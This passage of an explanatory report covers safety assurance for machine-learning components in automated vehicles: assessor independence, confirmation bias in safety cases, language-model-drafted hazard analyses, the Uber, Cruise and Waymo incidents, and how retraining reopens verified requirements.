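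An assessor who did not write the safety analysis may still lack independence. For example, an assessor whose manager loses a bonus if the release is late has a reason to overlook problems. ISO 26262 requires more independence at higher integrity levels. For ASIL D, the highest level, the assessor may work for the same company, but the department that did the work must not control the assessor's management, resources or authority over the release. Assessors also need access to the evidence and enough knowledge of machine learning to question it.

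SMIRK shows how hard this is to arrange. A separate company verified the model, but the reviewers who inspected the requirements all came from organisations in the project. Three of the paper's authors decided that the final tests of the two main requirements had passed. Because the industrial partners worried about liability, the team largely removed the records of who had contributed what, which an assessor would want to know. The inspections were still useful, because they led the team to add the requirement about pedestrians' appearance, which is the one the construction worker calls into question.

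Who carries out the outside check depends on the industry:

- Cars: in Europe, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, usually with the help of a testing organisation that it has designated. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.
- Aircraft: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in Europe certify the design. The FAA delegates part of the checking to engineers whom the manufacturer employs.
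- Medical devices: in the European Union, private "notified bodies", which governments designate, assess most devices above the lowest risk class. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews higher-risk devices before sale.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires the approval authority to examine the manufacturer's safety concept and development processes as well as the car. It covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on wider rules for automated driving systems. The draft called for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of cars in service. UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them.

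### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Critics of assurance cases, including Leveson, who developed STPA, object that the format encourages confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that its product is safe may look harder for evidence that supports this claim than for evidence against it.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

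The same can happen to the analyses that support the argument. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) write in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. If engineers fill in the FMEA table after settling the design, the table can only justify decisions they have already made.

Supporters of assurance cases have three main replies. One is to include counter-arguments in the case. Next to each claim, the team writes down what would make it false and then investigates. For SMIRK, the team could have written, "The input checker rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training images." Anyone investigating this would have compared the misses for each figure and found the problem with the construction worker. But a team can choose objections it knows how to answer.

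Another approach is to have someone outside the team try to show, in writing, that the system is unsafe. This helps only if the developers have to answer the objections before release and the outsider can see the test data as well as the summary.

The remaining way to check the analysis is to attach a measurable indicator to each important assumption and monitor it while the system is in service. If the safety case assumes that drivers take over within five seconds after 99 percent of requests, the company can count how often they do. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for such indicators. They can reveal an error that every reviewer missed, but people may already have been at risk by then.

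### Can a language model write the analysis?

An FMEA or a fault tree takes experts weeks, and a language model can draft one in minutes. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarises several experiments on the quality of such drafts:

- In an early study of hazard analysis, 64 percent of the model's responses contained useful information.
- In an experiment on HAZOP, between 19 and 37 percent of the scenarios from four leading models were valid.
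- In a study of STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

These percentages cover only what the models wrote, including how much of it was wrong. They do not measure how many real hazards the models left out, which matters more for safety. An expert can take the time to delete an invented hazard, but nobody will add a requirement for a hazard missing from the list. To measure omissions, researchers need a system whose hazards they already know well, including those discovered only after release. They also have to make sure the model did not learn those hazards from published accident reports.

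Siddique argues that a model-written draft can also make the human reviewer worse at finding omissions, for four reasons. The draft influences which kinds of hazard the reviewer considers. The reviewer spends most of the time checking what is already there. Reviewers also doubt their own findings if the draft does not include them, and managers who see a draft produced in minutes shorten the schedule.

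His mathematical model combines these effects. Suppose an expert working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards and the language model finds 65 percent. The expert then reviews the draft. Siddique assumes that the four effects leave 80, 30, 70 and 60 percent of the expert's ability to find something new. The share of all hazards that the two find together is

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

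The expert finds fewer than 9 percent of the hazards that the draft omitted, so the final list includes well below the 85 percent of hazards that the expert would have found alone. If the expert makes a list first and then asks the language model for additions, the calculated share is 90 percent.

Siddique states that the four values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. The conclusion depends heavily on them. If the draft did not impair the reviewer at all, the same formula would give about 95 percent, better than either working alone. The paper also miscalculates the share of hazards a language model would have to find to avoid making the result worse. It gives at least 74 percent, but its own formula gives about 84 percent with these values.

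Some experimental evidence supports the general concern. In a field experiment with 758 business consultants, which Siddique cites, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were not analysing hazards, so the size of the effect may differ for safety engineers. Until someone runs the experiment with safety engineers, having them write their own list first is a precaution that takes little effort.

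Assessors also need to know how a team produced its analysis, because two teams can produce identical FMEA tables in very different ways. Siddique suggests asking which tasks the language model performed, whether anyone has shown that it is good enough at them, and where each entry came from. A dated list that the engineers wrote before they saw the model's draft would help answer these questions. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 has an annex on AI-based tools, but Siddique argues that approving the tool is not enough, since the same tool can help or harm depending on when people use it.

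Language models can be used in a more controlled way to clarify requirements. Mavridou and colleagues propose a tool called REACT, which uses a language model to rewrite an ambiguous English requirement as several precise versions. For example, "The car shall brake when the detector reports a pedestrian for three frames" could mean three frames in a row or any three frames within a second. The tool looks for a situation where the versions lead to different behaviour, such as a report that disappears for one frame, and prompts the engineer to say what the car should do. It then translates the chosen version into formal logic, checks it for conflicts with other requirements and generates test cases.

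This leaves the decision to a person and gives them a concrete question to answer. It does not help if none of the versions is what the engineer meant, or if the original requirement is wrong. Mavridou and colleagues present the tool as an idea and give no error rates, so a team that uses it still has to review the final requirements against the hazards.

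## Where have requirements failed to reach deployed systems, and what do updates change?

Even if a reviewer approves every requirement on paper, the car on the road may not meet them. The developers may have missed a requirement, written one but not implemented it, or implemented it but let another part of the system defeat it. Three cases with automated cars in the United States illustrate these possibilities. Investigators have published more about what the cars did than about what the companies had written down beforehand, so deciding which kind of failure each case shows takes some inference.

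### Uber: a pedestrian where the software expected none

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

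The self-driving Uber SUV's sensors had detected the woman. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the software changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. With each change, it disregarded her earlier movement, which made it harder to tell where she was going. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and that engineers had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision.

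The software did not brake immediately even when it detected the danger. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a function called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking by one second to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. A car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres in that time.

Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to deal with such situations, but she was watching a video on her phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's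 insufficient oversight of testing.

The system appears to have lacked a requirement to brake for someone crossing there. A requirement that an attentive operator take over did exist, at least as an assumption, but Uber had not done enough to ensure it was met.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is a useful check of the fix, but it covers only one pedestrian, whose movements the engineers already knew.

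### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries, as Fortune (2024) reports.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this decision to software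 that was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and where the robotaxi itself was.

Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The software could also make an emergency stop, which was needed here, but wrong information led it to pull over instead. This looks mainly like a case where an interaction kept a requirement from being met, which is the kind of problem STPA is meant to find. It would have helped to also require that, after a collision, the car shall not move until it has established that nobody is underneath. An error about the point of impact would then not have been enough to set the car in motion.

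The evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the published report, notes that the report's technical part is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and GM are both clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main part.

In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that it had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission, according to a statement by Cruise.

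### Waymo: an update that set two rules against each other

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis already stopped for such buses. They also had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses.

Waymo wrote NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which traces a failure to the company's software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After it went to most of the fleet in mid-September, some cars stopped for a school bus, determined that they were blocking it, and drove on.

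The cars had been meeting the requirement until a change to a third function made two existing rules conflict. Waymo does not say whether the change involved retraining a model, but retraining a prediction model could have the same effect.

The dates below come from the recall report, a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD, 2025), and NTSB and NHTSA investigation records.

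| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after 5 November |
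| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin while students are boarding |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so the five violations after 5 November do not prove that it failed. The later violations show that cars with the update could still pass a stopped bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the districts had counted 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

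The January incident had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

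An incident in Atlanta that prompted NHTSA's investigation suggests another cause. Waymo said its car approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. In the recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the conflict between the two rules, fewer than the violations in Austin alone. Fixing that conflict would not help when a car cannot see the lights or gets a wrong answer from Michigan.

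NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency now says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it is still looking for the causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

These counts do not show whether the repair reduced the risk, because the period after it is much longer. Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, with 10 violations in the 9 weeks before the repair and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most of the violations would have happened after the repair, even though the rate fell from 1 in 4,500 encounters to 1 in 10,000. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and handle them better than human drivers do. To check this, an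 outsider would need the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

### What an earlier analysis could have found

The entries below are inferences made in hindsight. It is much easier to identify the right scenario after it has happened than to pick it beforehand from a list of several hundred.

| Gap | Analysis that could have exposed it | Evidence that could have closed it |
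|---|---|---|
| Uber: no timely braking for a person away from a crossing | HAZOP on the data flow from classification to path prediction | Night-time track tests in which a dummy with a bicycle crosses the road, with limits on when braking starts |
| Uber: an operator who does not watch the road | STPA with the operator as a controller | Records of where operators look on long drives, and their reaction times in staged emergencies |
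| Cruise: the car moves with someone underneath | Fault tree with this as the top event | Track tests with a dummy under the car while engineers feed the software a false report of a side impact |
| Waymo: the car stops for a bus and then leaves | STPA of the decision to drive on, repeated after the change to prediction | Replays of school bus encounters with the new software, in which every car waits until the stop arm retracts |
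| Waymo: a remote assistant gives a wrong answer | FMEA row for each possible wrong answer | Assistants' error rate on recordings with known answers, and tests of how the car handles a wrong one |

The Cruise test would also have to include real side impacts, since a car that never pulls over could cause a second collision. For Waymo, the team would need simulation or track tests as well as replays, because the bus in a recording cannot react to a car that behaves differently from the original one.

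### Why retraining reopens old requirements

In ordinary code, a programmer can often show that a change affects only certain functions. A programmer has no such assurance with a neural network, because the same weights contribute to its answers for many inputs. When a team retrains a detector on more rainy images, training also changes the weights the detector uses in sunshine. The retrained detector is a different model, so earlier test results do not describe it.

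In this invented example, a team retrains its pedestrian detector to reduce misses in heavy rain. It tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians.

| Group | Pedestrians | Permitted misses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users, all weather | 500 | 3.0% | 8 (1.6%) | 24 (4.8%) |
| Others, heavy rain | 1,500 | 3.5% | 36 (2.4%) | 21 (1.4%) |
| Others, dry weather | 8,000 | 1.0% | 64 (0.8%) | 40 (0.5%) |
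| All | 10,000 | None set | 108 (1.08%) | 85 (0.85%) |

Average accuracy rises from 98.92 to 99.15 percent, and performance in rain, which the team wanted to fix, has improved. But the new version fails the requirement for wheelchair users, which the old one met. This is unlikely to be chance, because a detector with a true miss rate of 3 percent or less would rarely have 24 misses in 500. A team that checked only the average and the rainy images would release this version.

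The totals may not show how many answers changed, as can also happen when a model moves to another chip. The detector might have corrected 60 old misses and made 37 new ones, and the team should check whether those 37 have something in common.

### From a change to the tests it requires

Change-impact analysis is the search for everything a change could affect. For a trained component, a team could do it in these steps:

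1. Record what changed, including images, labels, training settings, conversion software and surrounding code.
2. Follow the traceability links from the changed part to the requirements it serves and the hazards behind them.
3. List the components that use its output, and the requirements those components serve.
4. Decide which earlier evidence still applies, and write down why.
5. Test every requirement that the change has reopened.

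After a network is retrained, the safest starting assumption is that every requirement on it needs to be checked again. The third step matters most in the Waymo case. A search limited to the prediction software might have led only to tests of how well it predicts movements. Tracing the software's output further would have led to the feature for priority vehicles, and from there to the requirement to remain stopped for a school bus.

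Regression tests are tests that a team repeats after a change. Linking each test to a hazard helps the team understand what a failure means and prevents a better average from compensating for it. For the detector in the example, the release rule could require every group to meet its own limit. As with the stop-sign system in fog, the tests should include recordings of past failures, but these cannot replace new cases.

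The results then go to someone who has the authority to refuse the release and, ideally, the independence expected of a safety assessor. Frequent releases make this decision more important. If each release has a 2 percent chance of breaking a safety requirement without anyone noticing, a company that releases every two weeks has a 41 percent chance of at least one such unnoticed break in a year (1 − 0.98²⁶).

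Cars approved for release still have errors that the tests missed, so companies monitor them in service. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known school bus event, but the company did not finish repairing the affected cars until eight weeks later. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which would be roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

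A company can reduce exposure during those weeks by restricting operations. In its November letter, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused, according to the district (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

Waymo did restrict its cars when they drove into motorway construction zones the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also written by Waymo, describes six times in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramp. Waymo limited motorway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered construction zones, this time by driving between the cones that closed off a neighbouring lane. Waymo restricted motorway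 driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and started to resume motorway service on 25 June.

The April measures dealt with the kind of closure the cars had missed in Phoenix, but the broader hazard was driving at speed through a construction zone for any reason. Testing the measures against that hazard, with closures marked by cones as well as signs, might have revealed before May that it could still occur.

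### Who approves the next version?

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation, including planning for this phase, collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in the data and choosing countermeasures. Developers also have to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. If they retrain the model, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment follow.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA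 has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without another application.

For example, a company might sell software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the software still finds at least 92 percent of tumours for every scanner and age group. A version that found more tumours on average but only 88 percent for one scanner would fail. The plan would not cover extending the software to another disease, which would require a new review.

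Both approaches call for new evidence after retraining. Under an FDA plan, the regulator also examines the pass criteria before the manufacturer knows the results, which makes it harder to relax a limit that the new version has just missed. ISO's document is voluntary and cannot itself give a regulator that role. However, it covers problems that appear only in service, whereas an FDA plan authorises only changes the manufacturer could describe in advance.

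A similar plan for cars could have required Waymo to repeat its school bus tests after any change to its prediction software. This would have worked only if someone had already recognised that such changes could affect how the cars behave around school buses. A plan that required only tests of prediction accuracy would have allowed the same release.

Aviation has less settled rules for this phase. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for AI in operation remains vague or depends on processes that developers and operators set up themselves. The FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in service, and applies more oversight to those that continue to learn. A team that retrains its model every month falls between the two in practice, even if each version is fixed while in use.

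### What companies do in practice

Many car companies release software through automated pipelines that build, test and deliver each change, a practice called continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers about using ISO/PAS 8800 in such pipelines. They found that some individuals knew the document, but companies largely lacked formal, company-wide arrangements for following it. Problems arose throughout the process, so adding one safety check before release would not solve them.

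The interviewees also said that the heavy verification workload leads to shortcuts, and that many combinations of hardware and software all need testing. If a company has to retest 40 requirements on each of 12 vehicle variants, one update produces 480 results. Automation can run many of these tests, and the interviewees were open to using AI for more of the work, but they insisted that a person remain involved and accountable.

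Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend making conformance part of daily development instead of checking it afterwards. They note that late corrections are especially expensive for AI, because a team may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again. They drew up charts that show where people must oversee the work and which clauses matter most at each stage, and six interviewees evaluated the charts. The study is too small to show how common the shortcuts are across the industry, and the evaluation did not measure whether the charts prevent faulty releases.
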